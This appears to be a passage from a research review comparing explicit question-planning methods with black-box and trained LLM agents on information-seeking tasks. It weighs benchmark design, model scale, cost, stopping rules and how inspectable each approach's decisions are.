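Many planners start with a list that contains the right answer. UoT with GPT-4 found 71% of the 111 common items in Twenty Questions when given the list. In MT-InfoSeek, GPT-5 found 54% of what appear to be the same items without a planner or a list. The two tests also used different models to answer the questions, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4 with a planner asks better questions. CUP's 300 candidates also always include the target, but a real shopper may want something the shop doesn't sell.

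The answer format can also decide the result. Picking one of 300 equally likely products takes log<sub>2</sub> 300, or about 8.2 bits, of information. Five yes/no answers provide at most 5 bits, which still leaves about nine products. A question with four options can provide 2 bits, so five of them could in theory identify the product. CUP offers two to four options per question. If UoT asked only yes/no questions in that test, the format could account for much of the gap between the two methods.

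CUP's simulated user was also unusually easy to understand. The simulated user's instructions for each question included the option that matched the target product, so its replies nearly always agreed with the table CUP used to remove candidates. A person might call a navy dress blue when the catalogue lists it as black, and CUP would then permanently remove the right product.

Most of the large gains come from experiments with small or old models. Ling and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and UoT's main results come from GPT-4. A small model may keep track of 300 products poorly, while a program can filter them without error. If so, the comparison partly measures how well the model keeps track of products, which a larger model may do well enough without a program.

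The systems being compared also differ in training data, as PEP and the trained system it was compared with did. They rarely use equal amounts of computing either, though UoT still outperformed Tree of Thoughts when both used about the same amount.

Researchers usually run the rival methods themselves, and the results vary a lot. BED-LLM beat direct prompting by 22 points in the CUP study but trailed the untrained model by 17.5 points on ConditionalQA. This difference is partly due to the tasks, but a planner also has many settings, and its inventors know best how to choose them.

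### Whether stronger models still benefit

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested the same planning rules on weak and strong models. In their version of Battleship, an agent looks for ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. It can fire up to 40 shots and ask a partner who sees the whole board up to 15 yes/no questions.

A language model proposes questions and translates each one into a short computer program. Running the program on many possible boards gives the question's expected information gain. One rule picks the question with the highest gain, and another picks the square most likely to contain a ship. Under a third rule, the agent asks another question only if the expected chance of a hit afterward is higher than the chance now.

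Grand and colleagues scored the shots from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the ships. Using all three rules raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without the rules. Llama 4 Scout with the rules beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games, at about 1% of the cost.

But GPT-5 did not gain significantly from the rule for questions or the rule for shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something similar internally. Because of the cost, they did not test the full set of rules on GPT-5, so it could still have benefited from the rule for when to ask. Even the two weaker models gained less than 0.03 in score from better questions alone. Most of their improvement came from the rules for using answers and timing questions.

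Other results also suggest that the advantage of explicit planning shrinks as models improve. They include BED-LLM's modest lead over the Gemma 4 reasoning model and the customer-service tests in which an adapted value-of-information rule did not beat free questioning.

The evidence is far from conclusive. CA-BED still helped DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model than those in the CUP study, although the comparison was with direct prompting. GPT-5 also failed to get enough information in over a third of the hardest gene problems, so a planner could still help. Reasoning ability doesn't guarantee good questions. On the writing tasks in Huang and colleagues' 2025 study, their trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 18% higher than the reasoning model o3-mini on automatic measures. A convincing test would compare a current reasoning model with and without a planner on a hard task, using the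 same amount of computing.

### Cost, stopping and inspection

Explicit planning takes a lot of computation when a language model does the scoring. With 15 questions and 15 hypotheses, BED-LLM needs 225 sets of answer probabilities per turn. Planning takes much less computation when ordinary code does the calculations. CUP makes fewer than three calls to its language model per turn, and its search took about 4 seconds for films and 9 for household goods. Even a few seconds may annoy someone in a live chat, but a reasoning model can also be slow and costly, as GPT-5 was in Battleship. Trained questioners are usually the quickest to run because their heavy computation happens during training.

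BED-LLM also needs the model's probabilities for possible next words, whereas UoT, CUP and GPS need only text. These probabilities may be wrong, and *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* describes accurate estimates of information gain as very difficult to obtain in practice. Black-box agents can ask questions without these probabilities, but a developer who wants to train a model to ask questions needs access to its weights or a service that offers training.

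Black-box agents are better suited to open-ended goals, because an explicit planner needs hypotheses and GPS needs documents that contain rules. Ling and colleagues suggest replacing CUP's list with hypotheses that a language model generates during the conversation, but they have not tested this. UoT's performance fell sharply when it had to generate its own list of diseases.

With an explicit planner, a developer can decide when the agent should stop asking questions. Changing CUP's 80% confidence threshold to anything from 60% to 90% made little difference to its success rate. But the threshold doesn't prevent mistakes. In one failed conversation, the right product rose from 73rd of 300 candidates to third of six, and CUP then recommended a different one. Black-box agents must learn or judge when to stop. In Battleship, the weaker models used nearly all 15 questions, mostly at the start,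 while GPT-5 and human players used about eight and kept some of them for later in the game.

An explicit planner also leaves a record of why it asked a question. A developer can see the probabilities and scores behind the question, change one, and check whether the planner would have asked a different one. With GPS, someone who knows the benefit rules could find a condition that the model had misread. But the record doesn't show where a language model's own estimates came from or why it proposed those questions.

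A reasoning model's written reasoning is the only record of how it chose a question. Huang and colleagues found that, in the logic problems, models whose reasoning focused on the facts they needed were more likely to obtain enough information. General remarks that more information was needed did not predict whether they would obtain it. A reader can therefore learn something from which facts the reasoning covers, but can't use it to recalculate the model's choice of question.

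### The best case for each approach

Explicit planning is best suited to jobs with a known set of possible answers, such as finding a product in a catalogue or applying published benefit rules. Code can check every reply against every remaining option, so a small, cheap model can do well. The agent can ask different people different questions under the same rule, and staff can check whether it followed that rule. The advantage is greatest when mistakes are serious and someone may have to justify the decision. It depends on the set of options being complete and on people giving answers that match its categories.

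The case for black-box planning is strongest when nobody can list the possible needs in advance. Someone who asks for help with a speech may mention in passing that the last speaker offended the audience, and that may matter more than anything on a prepared list. A strong model can follow up on the remark, whereas an explicit planner whose 15 hypotheses cover only length and tone would not. If the same kind of request comes up thousands of times, developers can also train the model on past conversations.
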